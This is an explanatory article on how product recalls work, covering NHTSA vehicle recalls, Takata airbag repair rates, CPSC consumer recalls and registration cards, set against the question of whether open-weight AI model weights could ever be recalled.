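# Product recalls and open-weight AI models: why recall depends on traceable products and what copied weights lack

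## What is a recall, and what does it need to work?

A product recall is an action to retrieve, repair or disable units of a product that have already reached distributors or users. It usually happens after the maker or a regulator finds that the product is dangerous or breaks a safety rule. Recalls are routine. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* (2026), a handout for drivers, reports that the United States had 982 vehicle safety recalls in 2025, affecting over 30 million vehicles, and that millions of vehicles remain unrepaired.

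Some AI companies publish their models as files that anyone can download. If one of those models turns out to be dangerous, a recall is the obvious response. Whether it could work depends on whether the model has what recalls of cars, toys and medicines rely on. Most of this goes unnoticed because it is already in place when a recall begins.

Three US federal agencies oversee most of these recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, covers vehicles, tires, child car seats and other vehicle equipment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most other household and leisure goods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers food, medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco products. The firm that made or sold the product normally collects or repairs it, while the agency supervises.

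### Recall, withdrawal, correction and end of life

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which governs the safety of consumer products, defines a recall as any measure aimed at getting back a product that consumers already have. It defines a withdrawal as any measure aimed at keeping a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Suppose a kettle maker learns that the handle can snap. Telling shops to take the kettle off their shelves is a withdrawal, which protects only people who have not yet bought one. Asking buyers to send their kettles back is a recall.

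A correction in place changes a product without moving it. The FDA's definition, in eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), covers repair, adjustment, relabeling, inspection (including patient monitoring) and even destruction, as long as the product isn't first moved somewhere else. For example, a technician who adjusts a faulty pump at a hospital has corrected it. Most car recalls come close to this, since the owner drives to a dealer, has a part replaced and drives the same car home. Some products also have an update channel, a connection that lets the maker change or disable them after sale without moving them.

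An end-of-life notice is a software maker's announcement that a version will get no more fixes after a given date. The maker can issue one without a particular defect, and it comes with no repair or refund. Installed copies keep running with whatever faults they have, and the maker takes on no duty to locate those copies.

The US uses "recall" more loosely than Europe does, which can mislead people reading recall headlines. The CPSC's rules define it as any one or more of the actions that certain safety orders require (GPO, 2012). The statute behind those orders lets the CPSC order a firm to stop distributing a product, post a notice on its website, write to known buyers, or repair, replace or refund the product (govinfo, *Title 15*). On a literal reading, a firm that stops sales and posts a warning has carried out a recall even if no unit comes back. In Europe, these actions would be called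 a withdrawal and a warning.

FDA regulations define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers illegal and would take action against, for example by seizing it. If the violation is minor, or there is none, the same action is called a "market withdrawal", as is routine stock rotation. If the goods never left the firm's direct control, the term is "stock recovery". Outside drug law, it is safer to use "withdrawal" in the European sense of stopping further supply while leaving units with the users who already have them.

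### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

The AI models behind chatbots consist largely of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Weights are stored in one or more files. A separate program loads them, converts a user's text into numbers, runs those numbers through the weights and converts the result back into text. Anyone with the files, such a program and a powerful enough computer has a working model.

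A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or another company. Users send requests to the server, which does the computing and returns only the answer. Bengio and colleagues give Claude 4, from the US company Anthropic, as one example. Some companies also let customers train a hosted model further on their own material, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the customers never receive the weights.

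An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company can release the weights of some models and not others. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, but offered GPT-5 through its servers. Users typically download weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. They can then alter the weights to make new models, called derivatives, for example by training them further, merging them with another model's weights, or compressing them.

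"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach conditions. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, are restrictive enough that Llama does not usually count as open source. For a recall, the license matters less than the file, because the file runs just as well for someone who ignores the license's restrictions.

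Hosted and open-weight models differ most when something needs fixing. The company behind a hosted model changes the copy on its servers, and every user gets the changed model. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the publisher cannot guarantee users will adopt it. They also hold that released weights cannot be recalled at all. Testing that claim requires knowing what an ordinary recall needs to work.

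### The conditions for a recall

A recall needs six conditions to work. The list is an analytical framework based on the problems that lawmakers and regulators have had to solve for physical products, and no statute or agency sets it out in this form.

1. Someone can identify the affected units. If the fault arose in one week's production, the firm has to be able to tell that week's units from the rest, and so does the person holding one. Every car has a unique vehicle identification number, 17 characters long, which an owner can read through the windshield and type into NHTSA's search page. The European Union requires consumer products to carry a type, batch or serial number, or some other identifying element. These do very different amounts of work. A serial number picks out one unit and a batch number one production run, while a type number picks out only the model, so a firm that prints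 nothing else may have to recall every unit of that model it ever sold.

2. A responsible firm exists within the regulator's reach. Somebody has to pay for the repairs and answer for them. For goods made abroad, the European answer is to keep a product off the market unless a firm established inside the Union takes responsibility for it, with that firm's name and address on the product, its packaging or its papers. Bankruptcy poses the same problem at home. Under the US vehicle safety law, in govinfo's *Title 49*, a car maker that files for bankruptcy keeps its recall duties, and those duties count as a priority claim of the US government. Priority is worth only as much as the money left in the firm.

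3. The firm can find and contact the holder. For cars there is a register to work from, and the notice provision in govinfo's *Title 49* directs recall letters to each person registered under state law as the owner. Most other goods have nothing comparable. The CPSC can order a firm to write to every person it *knows* received the product, which may be very few people if the firm sold through shops. Public notice on websites, radio and television has to cover the rest. Even the vehicle system leaks, and NHTSA warns owners of used cars that recall notices may not be reaching them.

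4. The holder has a reason to act. The toaster has worked for three years, the letter looks like advertising, and the repair takes an afternoon. Lawmakers have dealt mainly with the money. Vehicle repairs are free, and under a CPSC repair, replacement or refund order the firm also has to reimburse a consumer's reasonable and foreseeable expenses. Refunds are less generous than they sound, because a car maker can deduct depreciation, and the seller of a consumer product can deduct an allowance for use once the buyer has had it for a year. The duty to fix a car free of charge also lapses if its first buyer bought it more than 15 years before the recall. So the incentive weakens as products age. It may vanish altogether for a holder who likes the product exactly as it is, hazard included.

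5. The remedy makes the unit harmless. A repair can fail. If a car maker does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it has to replace it or refund the price, and a failure to do so within 60 days of the owner bringing the car in is presumptive evidence that it took too long. For consumer goods, the CPSC can amend a firm's plan when it finds the plan ineffective. A refund needs particular care, since it compensates the buyer and does nothing to the object unless somebody also collects it or destroys it.

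6. No new units appear. A firm can work through a fixed stock of dangerous units only if the stock really is fixed. A US dealer told of a defect in a new car on the lot may not deliver it until someone has repaired it. A CPSC order on govinfo can bar a firm from making the product for sale, selling it or importing it. Tires get a rule of their own, because a recalled tire can easily end up on somebody else's car: the manufacturer has to include in its recall plan some way of preventing their resale.

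### How losses add up

A responsible firm is either there or not, and without one the rest hardly matters. Most of the other conditions hold for some units and fail for others, and the failures compound. Write *t* for the share of affected units that the firm can trace to a holder, *c* for the share of those holders whom its notice reaches, *a* for the share of the people reached who act, and *r* for the share of the units they bring forward that the remedy makes harmless. The share of all affected units that ends up fixed is then

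$$F = t \times c \times a \times r$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the firm can trace 90% of units, its notice reaches 80% of their holders, 60% of those people act, and the repair always works. Then F = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.432, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 units, the firm can trace 900, it reaches the holders of 720, and 432 get repaired. Although each step succeeds more often than not, 568 dangerous units remain unrepaired.

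The total cannot be higher than the smallest share in the chain, so the weakest step is usually the one to work on. In this example, perfect tracing would raise the total from 43% to only 48%, while persuading everyone who receives the notice to act on it would raise the total to 72%. If any share is zero, the total is zero.

Each share applies only to the units left after the previous step, so borrowing figures from elsewhere is risky. For example, people who registered a product with its maker are probably more willing than average to answer a recall letter, so their response rate would overstate the response to expect from owners who didn't register.

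The formula leaves out some repairs because it counts only those prompted by direct notice to known holders. Public announcements also reach some people whom the firm cannot trace. In the example, direct notice misses the holders of 280 units. If a quarter of them hear about the recall on the news and 40% of that quarter respond, another 28 units get fixed and the total rises to 46%. The gain is small because most of these holders never hear the announcement, and most of those who hear it don't respond.

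It is also too optimistic in assuming that supply has stopped. If shops sell 300 more faulty units during the recall and none are repaired, the firm has still fixed 432 units, but out of 1,300, so the share falls to 33%.

Regulators mostly see the end of the chain. The usual measure is the completion rate, which is the share of recalled units that the firm has repaired, replaced, refunded or taken back. The CPSC calls it the correction rate. It leaves out *r*, because botched repairs count as repairs. It also doesn't show at which step units were lost. A completion rate of 43% could come from the example above, or from a firm that could trace only 43% of its units and fixed all of those. The firm in the example needs to give its customers a better reason to respond, while the one that couldn't trace its units needs better sales records.

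## How does a vehicle recall reach the car's owner?

Cars are about the easiest consumer product to recall, because makers can find owners by matching each car's identification number with state registration records. States keep these records mainly to tax and police vehicles. Even with the records, about a third of recalled vehicles in the United States are still unrepaired more than a year after a repair became available.

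### From the defect decision to the repair

A recall starts when either the maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. If the maker won't decide, 49 U.S.C. 30118 lets the government do so. The maker has five working days from its decision to notify NHTSA, according to a 2018 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*.

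This notice is called a Part 573 report, after the part of the federal regulations that prescribes it. It describes the defect and the planned free repair, gives the number and types of vehicles affected, and explains how the maker identified them. Identifying them often depends on another firm's records. The auditors found that 65% of passenger vehicle recalls between 2012 and 2016 involved a part from an outside supplier. A supplier that recalls a part has to tell NHTSA which car makers bought it.

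The maker then needs a list of vehicle identification numbers (VINs). According to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification and Reporting*, a statement justifying recall paperwork, any maker that builds at least 25,000 light vehicles a year must let the public search its recalls by VIN and supply the same data to NHTSA's website. It must also update each recalled vehicle's repair status at least once a week for 15 years. A mechanic or used-car buyer can therefore find out whether a particular car still needs its repair without knowing who has owned it.

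To write to the owners, the maker has to match the VINs with names and addresses. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), most makers buy this information from data companies, which collect it from state departments of motor vehicles (DMVs). A federal privacy law restricts the use of DMV records but makes an exception for safety recalls. NHTSA estimates that makers send 51.4 million recall letters a year at an average of $1.53 each, including printing, postage and the purchase of addresses, for a total of about $79 million. The cost of tracing owners is low because the states already keep records of who owns each vehicle.

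Under 49 CFR Part 577, the maker must send the letter by first-class mail within 60 days of its report to NHTSA, even if replacement parts aren't available yet. In that case, the maker sends an interim warning, then a second letter once the repair is available. The maker can't tell from mailing a letter whether the owner has read it, and NHTSA has proposed that makers also notify owners electronically.

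The owner takes the car to a franchised dealer for the free repair. 49 U.S.C. 30120 bans the sale or lease of unrepaired new vehicles. Rental companies may not rent out unrepaired vehicles either, but no federal law bans used-car dealers from selling them.

Finally, the maker sends NHTSA progress reports for eight consecutive quarters, then three annual reports. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) lists what the maker must count in them: vehicles repaired, vehicles inspected and found not to need repair, and vehicles that were exported, stolen or scrapped, or whose owners the maker could not reach.

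### How many vehicles get repaired

NHTSA's latest overall figure, from its 2026 report to Congress, is an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The average is weighted by recall size and includes only recalls with at least five quarters of progress reports. The agency's 2025 report gave a rate of 61% for light vehicles from the major makers, using recalls from 2010 to 2022. The yearly rate ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. The two reports cover different years and sets of vehicles, so the gap between their overall figures doesn't show that recalls have improved.

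NHTSA calculates the rate as

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles repaired}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable}} \times 100$$

Vehicles that passed inspection without needing a repair count as repaired, as do those returned to the maker's inventory. Subtracting vehicles from the denominator can raise the completion rate considerably. Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 600 and reports that 100 were scrapped. Its completion rate is 600 out of 900, or 67%, although it repaired only 60% of the cars it recalled. Excluding scrapped cars is sensible because they can't hurt anyone on the road. Exported cars are also excluded, but people abroad may still be driving them with the defect. Vehicles can be deducted by mistake, too. One organization NHTSA consulted found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit had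 been mislabeled as unreachable.

NHTSA takes all of these numbers from the makers. In 2018, the DOT Office of Inspector General criticized the agency for not verifying them, though it has the legal power to inspect and investigate. Makers told the auditors they gather repair counts from dealers and enter them into NHTSA's system by hand, and one company official said this had led to errors. The manager of NHTSA's recall division said it had no obligation to detect incorrect reports. By contrast, the CPSC said its investigators visited companies, distributors and shops to check the information for roughly 60% of its recalls.

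In its written reply, NHTSA refused to divert resources to routine checks of makers' figures without a reason to doubt them. The division responsible had eight people at the time. The agency pointed out that US vehicle safety law relies on makers to certify their own compliance, with civil and criminal penalties for false information. It agreed to consider acting where there were signs of inaccuracy. This didn't satisfy critics such as the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Its director, Jason Levine, told Consumer Reports that the public had no other way to know how many defective vehicles were on the road.

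The reply also leaves a practical problem, because a penalty for false reporting deters a maker only if somebody might notice the falsehood. In its 2025 report, NHTSA said it still could not verify either the repairs or the deductions with the data it receives. The repair counts are probably more reliable than the deductions, because makers pay dealers for recall work and have their own reasons to check the bills. A deduction for a car that has left the country involves no such bill.

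### Age, parts and delays

Recall completion rates fall steeply as vehicles get older. For recalls begun between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA found a rate of 84.1% when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, 62.6% when it was four to nine, and 34.2% when it was ten or older. These groups are rough because makers report one total for each recall, not a total for each model year. A recall of 99,000 new cars and 1,000 old ones goes into the same group as one with those numbers reversed.

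NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) tried to isolate the effect of age with a statistical model of 2,171 recalls. According to the report, each additional year of age cuts the odds of repair by 23%. The odds are the share of vehicles repaired divided by the share not repaired. The 23% figure seems to be a mistake, because the coefficient in the appendix is −0.23 on a logarithmic scale, which is a cut of about 21%. Either way, the effect adds up quickly. A recall with 80% completion has odds of 4 to 1. If its oldest vehicle were five years older and nothing else changed, the coefficient implies that the odds would drop to about 1.27 to 1, or 56% completion.

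The same report breaks completion down by component for recalls begun from 2014 to 2018. Most components came out between 60% and 70% over the whole period. Electrical systems reached only 51.5% and suspensions 45.5%. The yearly figures are much less orderly:

| Component | 2014 recalls | 2016 recalls | 2018 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power train | 68.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% |
| Electrical system | 49.0% | 59.7% | 82.2% |
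| Suspension | 53.3% | 43.5% | 34.9% |
| Tires and wheels | 49.3% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Parking brakes | 96.1% | 88.4% | 54.9% |
| Takata air bags | 27.7% | 53.0% | 59.7% |

A few very large recalls, of old cars one year and new cars another, could easily make completion rates fall for parking brakes and rise for tires. That seems more likely than a change in how much owners care about each part. The 2025 report supports this explanation. NHTSA considered 13 possible factors, including the component, and kept the three that best predicted completion: the age of the oldest vehicle, the maker, and the delay before a repair was available.

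Delays in offering a repair reduce the share of vehicles that get fixed. About 67% of vehicles were repaired when the maker could offer a repair within 60 days of its report to NHTSA, compared with about 45% when owners had to wait a year. The longest wait was 911 days. An owner who calls the dealer, hears that there are no parts and gives up may not respond to the second letter.

### Why older cars go unrepaired

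A new car tends to go back to the dealer for servicing or warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought it. A ten-year-old car may be with its third owner, who takes it to an independent garage. NHTSA reports that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address every year. In one pilot, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the owner registration information was inaccurate, mostly because the owner had sold the car or moved.

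One maker estimated that around 45% of owners with open recalls (recalls whose repair hasn't been done) might not be receiving its notices. The estimate doesn't apply to all recalled owners, because it leaves out those who got the letter and had the repair done. But many of the remaining owners may never have heard from the maker, rather than having ignored its notices.

Used-car dealers could catch these vehicles at the time of sale, since they have the car on the premises and can look up its VIN. Federal law doesn't require them to do this, and NHTSA links the gap to deaths in recalled vehicles that used-car dealers had sold. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, points out that federal law doesn't require private owners to get recall repairs either. The same is generally true for people who carry passengers for money in their own cars. About 16% of ridesharing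 vehicles had open safety recalls in August 2022, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023).

Some owners get the letter but put it aside. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as the main reason. The repair is free, but a day without the car may cost the owner money, especially a family with only one car or someone who drives a van for a living. Others took the letter for a scam or a sales pitch, and some misunderstood the danger. In interviews about exploding air bags, many owners thought the bag might just fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe.

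The available data can't separate these causes because NHTSA doesn't know owners' incomes, how serious they think the defect is or how far they live from a dealer. The "age" variable in its model therefore combines the effects of resale, lost addresses, expired warranties and poorer owners.

### The Takata air bags

The Takata recalls show how much of this loss a determined effort can recover. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an air bag by burning a propellant. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant can break down, and the canister may then burst in a crash and throw metal fragments into the cabin. Recalls began in 2008. They now involve 19 vehicle makers and about 67 million air bags in the United States, according to NHTSA's summary. Exploding inflators have killed 28 people in the country and injured at least 400, according to NHTSA figures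 cited in Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026).

Even an accurate VIN list can leave out most of the dangerous cars if the affected models have not all been identified, as happened early in the Takata airbag recalls. Takata had falsified test data since 2000 and pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA at first accepted Takata's statement that the defective inflators were only in Hondas, without checking which other makers had bought them. The recalls covered 4.4 million vehicles by mid-2013, 12.4 million by October 2014 and an estimated 37 million by January 2018.

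NHTSA expected recalls to reach 65% completion after 18 months, but 22 of the 24 Takata recalls that the auditors could measure against that target fell short. In January 2010, an official noted that Honda's recall was only 20% complete after a year and suggested a follow-up letter. The auditors found no evidence that NHTSA acted on the suggestion.

In 2015, NHTSA took control of the repair schedule, sending scarce parts first to older cars in hot, humid regions, and an independent monitor began overseeing the recalls. Makers had to contact each owner at least once a month until they had repaired the car or otherwise accounted for it. The monitor also recommended at least three channels beyond the usual letter, such as postcards, calls and texts.

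Progress was slow but substantial. In September 2017, 64% of the 31.5 million vehicles under recall were unrepaired, according to the monitor's figures reported by Insurance Journal (2017). NHTSA announced that average repair rates rose by 30% during 2018, while the number of unrepaired vehicles in the highest-risk groups halved in a year. By January 2020, makers had repaired 36 million air bags and had about 15.9 million left to repair, according to Axios (2020). Four years later, GAO put the completion rate at almost 80%.

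The completion rate in the 2020 count also depends on which air bags are included. Of the roughly 56 million recalled air bags, about 4 million were neither repaired nor waiting for repair. Presumably most were in cars that makers had written off as scrapped, exported or otherwise out of reach. The completion rate is 69% without these air bags and 64% with them.

Several of the monitor's pilots got around the stale addresses or the distrust by using a different messenger. NHTSA's 2026 report gives the results:

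- In 2019 makers and state DMVs sent letters with the DMV's logo to about 4.6 million owners, and repair rates rose, in some cases by more than 300%.
- Virginia's toll authority emailed about 37,000 account holders whose cars had open Takata recalls. Completion was eight to ten times higher than with other methods.
- One maker worked with a vehicle auction house and repaired about 90% of the cars with open recalls traded there.

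The gains behind these multiples may be small, because NHTSA doesn't give the starting rates. Late in a recall, the willing owners have already been to the dealer, so an ordinary mailing may bring in very few cars. If it brings in 1%, a mailing that works eight times as well brings in only 8%. NHTSA admits that vehicle recalls lack a body of scholarly research that could show which messages cause people to act. The auction figure is easier to interpret because it is a share of known cars. It makes sense that the method worked, since the cars were already at the auction and nobody had to give up a day's driving.

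Even repeated attempts to reach an owner can fail to get a car repaired. Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011. The owner, who had bought the car in 2008, never had the repair done, and a fatal crash in Kentucky followed (Insurance Journal, 2022). In February 2026, FCA (formerly Fiat Chrysler) told owners to stop driving all of its vehicles with unrepaired Takata recalls, a warning that NHTSA lists among its consumer alerts.

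In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). About 1.12 million of them are in the United States. Their inflators contain a drying agent meant to prevent the original problem, but Honda's monitoring found signs that the propellant was breaking down in some of them. Neither company knew of any ruptures in these vehicles. Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* reports that Honda's recall covers cars originally sold *or ever registered* in certain hot, humid areas. Honda can apply this rule only because registration records preserve each car's history. The company starts sending interim letters on December 18.

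### Repair as a condition of registration

States already require owners to renew their vehicle registrations, so they could refuse renewal until a recall repair is done. NHTSA gave Congress several examples of governments that link registration to recall repairs. Germany withdraws the registration of vehicles whose owners ignore a recall. Australia and Japan temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, and Australia reached a 99.9% completion rate. California refuses renewal for cars with outstanding emissions recalls, though not for safety recalls in general.

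The Australian completion rate of 99.9% is far above anything in the American data. NHTSA's account omits the rate before the ban, so it's unclear how much the ban raised it. Still, a registration rule deals directly with the hardest group. It reaches the current owner even if the maker has the wrong address, and it gives indifferent owners a reason to act.

NHTSA stopped short of recommending that owners be required to complete recall repairs before renewing their registration. It warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on households with limited transportation, people who don't speak English and owners of older cars, who tend to have lower incomes. The objection has some merit, since someone who can't spare the car for a day may be even less able to lose its registration, particularly if the dealer has no parts. To address parts shortages, Germany requires manufacturers to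 confirm that parts are available before a recall starts. A 2015 bill in Congress would have made the repair a condition of renewal, but it did not become law.

NHTSA instead supports telling owners about open recalls when they register their vehicles. It has funded programs that do this in Maryland, California, Texas and Ohio. The programs notified people of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them, about one in five, repaired. Some of those owners would have gone to the dealer anyway, so the notices caused fewer than 2 million repairs.

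On December 1, 2026, Eric D. Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims, wrote to officials in 56 states and territories. He asked them to require recall repairs at registration renewal, safety inspection and change of ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

### Recalls delivered over the air

Some recalls no longer need a trip to the dealer. If the defect is in the software and the car has a data connection, the maker can send a corrected version over the air. This is still legally a recall, so the maker must file the same report with NHTSA and send the owner the same letter. NHTSA officials told GAO that they were seeing more of these recalls. NHTSA's 2025 report lists recalls with over-the-air remedies as high-risk, alongside those involving air bags.

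In the loss formula, a remote repair removes most of the gap between tracing a car and repairing it. The maker contacts the car directly, so it doesn't matter who owns it now or where they live, and the owner has little or nothing to do. A download can't fix a mechanical defect, such as a faulty Takata inflator, but a connection can still help the maker reach the driver. Some makers now show recall notices on the dashboard screen. Typically the notice appears when the car starts and comes back every seven days if the driver doesn't dismiss it.

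In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was concerned that the system's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla began sending cars a software update with extra warnings and checks that month, but the letters to owners were not due until February 2024.

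Tesla's remote update reached cars quickly, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it worked, after crashes involving cars that had received it. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A car whose owner had not opted in, or whose driver had reversed the change, would still count as repaired in the completion figures. In figures from NHTSA's 2021 report, Tesla's completion rate for recalls begun between 2014 and 2018 was 91.8%, compared with 59.8% for all makers. But Tesla's cars were fairly new, and Volvo reached 95.4% in the same period, so Tesla's high rate alone doesn't show how much remote updates raise completion.

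Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has an easier task because it controls the fleet that uses its software. On December 11, 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. Waymo updated its fleet between December 20 and January 12, 2024. In February, it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

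Waymo did not need a state register to find those cars, and no private owner could delay or reverse the update. Waymo still had to get the correction right. A company that runs a hosted AI model is in much the same position.

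## Why do consumer product recalls miss so many buyers?

Buyers don't have to register a toaster with the government, and a shop that sells one for cash keeps no record of who bought it. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) therefore announces most recalls to the general public. In a set of CPSC recall cases from the mid-2010s, firms documented a refund, repair or replacement for only about 6% of the affected units that consumers had bought.

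### From the firm's report to the public notice

According to GAO's 2020 audit, *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the CPSC immediately on learning that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC staff then open a case and decide whether the evidence supports a "preliminary determination" that the defect is a substantial hazard. If it does, they negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm and monitor whether the firm follows it. Under the Fast Track program, which began in 1995, a firm that promptly offers a recall can skip the preliminary determination.

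The CPSC negotiates recalls because forcing a firm to carry one out is slow. It generally has to hold an administrative hearing before it can order a recall, and the firm can then challenge the order in federal court. GAO counted six administrative cases for mandatory recalls between 2010 and its audit in 2020. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. By comparison, the CPSC coordinated 259 voluntary recalls covering about 20 million units in fiscal year 2019. While a mandatory case is pending, shops can keep selling the product unless the CPSC gets a court order to stop them. The government is seeking such an order against Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which it alleges have started hundreds of fires in homes. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes the legal provision behind the request as rarely used.

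Voluntary recalls can be slow too. In fiscal year 2019, CPSC staff reached a preliminary determination within 85 business days in only 12.5% of cases, against a target of 65%, though a government shutdown contributed to the delay. The CPSC also can't immediately warn the public while it negotiates, because the law requires it to let the firm comment first on the accuracy of what it plans to publish.

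Almost every recall plan offers a refund, a repair, a replacement or a choice among them. Federal law also bars anyone from selling a product under a CPSC recall, whether the recall is voluntary or ordered. This is stricter than the rule for cars, since used-car dealers may legally sell vehicles with unrepaired recalls. But someone selling an old high chair online may not know it was recalled.

Officials at a July 2017 workshop described two forms of public notice, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018). A press release goes out widely because the firm can't contact most buyers itself. A "recall alert" gets limited distribution, and a firm qualifies for one only if it shows it can contact all or virtually all buyers directly, by mail, email or telephone.

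A recall press release has to let readers work out whether they own the product. Patty Davis, then the agency's acting communications director, gave the example of a faulty part inside a furnace. Homeowners don't know which parts their furnace contains, but they can find its brand and model, so the agency prefers to announce a recall of the furnace and explain the faulty part later in the release.

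### Press releases and direct notice

The 6% figure comes from the same workshop. CPSC analysts had examined 865 closed cases involving product defects, leaving out recalls for violations of specific safety regulations. Carol Cave, a deputy director at the agency, told the workshop that the cases covered fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the period as 2014 to 2016.

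| Group of recalls | Completion rate among consumers |
|---|---|
| All products | about 6% |
| Announced by press release | 6% |
| Recall alerts, with direct notice | about 50% |
| Retail price under $20 | 4% |
| Retail price $1,000 to $4,999 | 15% |
| Retail price $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Personal care products | about 30% |

The analysts also reported an overall completion rate of 65%, but this isn't comparable to NHTSA's 65.8% for vehicles because the CPSC's figure includes stock that was still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, where a firm can find nearly all of it.

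The gap between 6% and 50% may partly reflect differences in the products recalled. Williams concluded that direct notice recalls "have proven to be the most effective recalls," but a firm can send direct notice only if it knows its buyers, and firms that know their buyers tend to sell different things. Walt Sanders, a consultant who had worked at the CPSC, told the workshop about a company whose $8,000 bicycle frames had cracked. The company had a list of all 425 buyers, who had far more reason to respond than someone with a $15 night-light, however the news reached them.

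Price alone probably can't explain the whole gap. If only price affected response, the rate for recall alerts would be some average of the rates in the price groups, so it could be no higher than the highest of them, which is about 32% (or 33% without one huge recall in the $1,000 to $4,999 group). Product type alone probably can't explain the gap either, since the highest rate of any category was about 30%, for personal care. Price and product type together could explain more. Direct notice may also have caused some of the high rates in these groups, which makes the causes harder to separate.

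The figure for personal care products includes two recalls of emergency transmitters, the devices that people press to call for help, with roughly 200,000 units each in consumers' hands. The response was very high. The firms had contact details for the users, and the users had an obvious reason to want a working transmitter, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

A few recalls can also dominate these averages. Removing one recall of about 1.6 million products, which had a very low response, raises the rate for the $1,000 to $4,999 group from 15% to about 33%. A change that large suggests that the analysts pooled units across recalls, weighting each recall by its size. If so, the two transmitter recalls might account for a good part of the 50% figure. Pooling would also mean that recall alerts covered at most about 2% of the units held by consumers, because a larger share would have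 pulled the overall rate visibly above the 6% for press releases.

Despite these problems, contacting the same buyers directly probably has a large effect, though smaller than 44 percentage points. People can't respond to a recall they haven't heard of, and a press release works only if owners see the news and realize it applies to something they have. Even recall alerts leave about half the units uncorrected. Since the firm can trace virtually every buyer in these cases, most of those units must remain uncorrected because owners don't read the message or decide not to act on it.

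Danger alone doesn't seem to raise the response to a recall. Recalls in which staff had made a preliminary determination of a substantial hazard had lower completion rates than Fast Track recalls. Cave offered no explanation. Fast Track firms had come forward promptly, so one guess is that their buyers heard sooner, while the product was still new. In three of the 865 cases, someone died after the recall had been announced.

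### Registration cards and tracking labels

Congress tried to create a list of owners for durable infant and toddler goods, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers. Since 2010, makers of these goods have had to attach a postage-paid registration card to each one, offer online registration and keep a record of the people who register. If parents register, the maker can contact them about a recall.

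Most parents don't register the infant and toddler products they buy. For *Product Registration Cards* (2016), a staff report to Congress, the CPSC sent forms to 37 firms that had recalled such products. Sixteen replied, covering 21 recalls and more than 2 million products. In the 18 recalls where some or all of the products came with registration cards, an average of 13% of buyers had registered, with a range of 1% to 45%.

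In the 12 recalls where every product had a card, buyers had returned only 12% of the cards, but firms tried to contact 34% of buyers directly. They found the additional names mainly in sales records and customer service databases. Some firms considered these databases more accurate than the cards, which arrived half completed or illegible. In one recall without cards, the firm reached every buyer through its sales records.

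On average, consumers returned or repaired 33% of the products in these 21 recalls. This is much higher than 6%, but it doesn't show that registration cards raised the rate. Fewer than half of the firms replied, and firms with better records or better results may have been more willing to reply. The report also averaged the rates of individual recalls, so a small successful recall counted as much as a large failure. Parents may also take more trouble over a crib than over a lamp.

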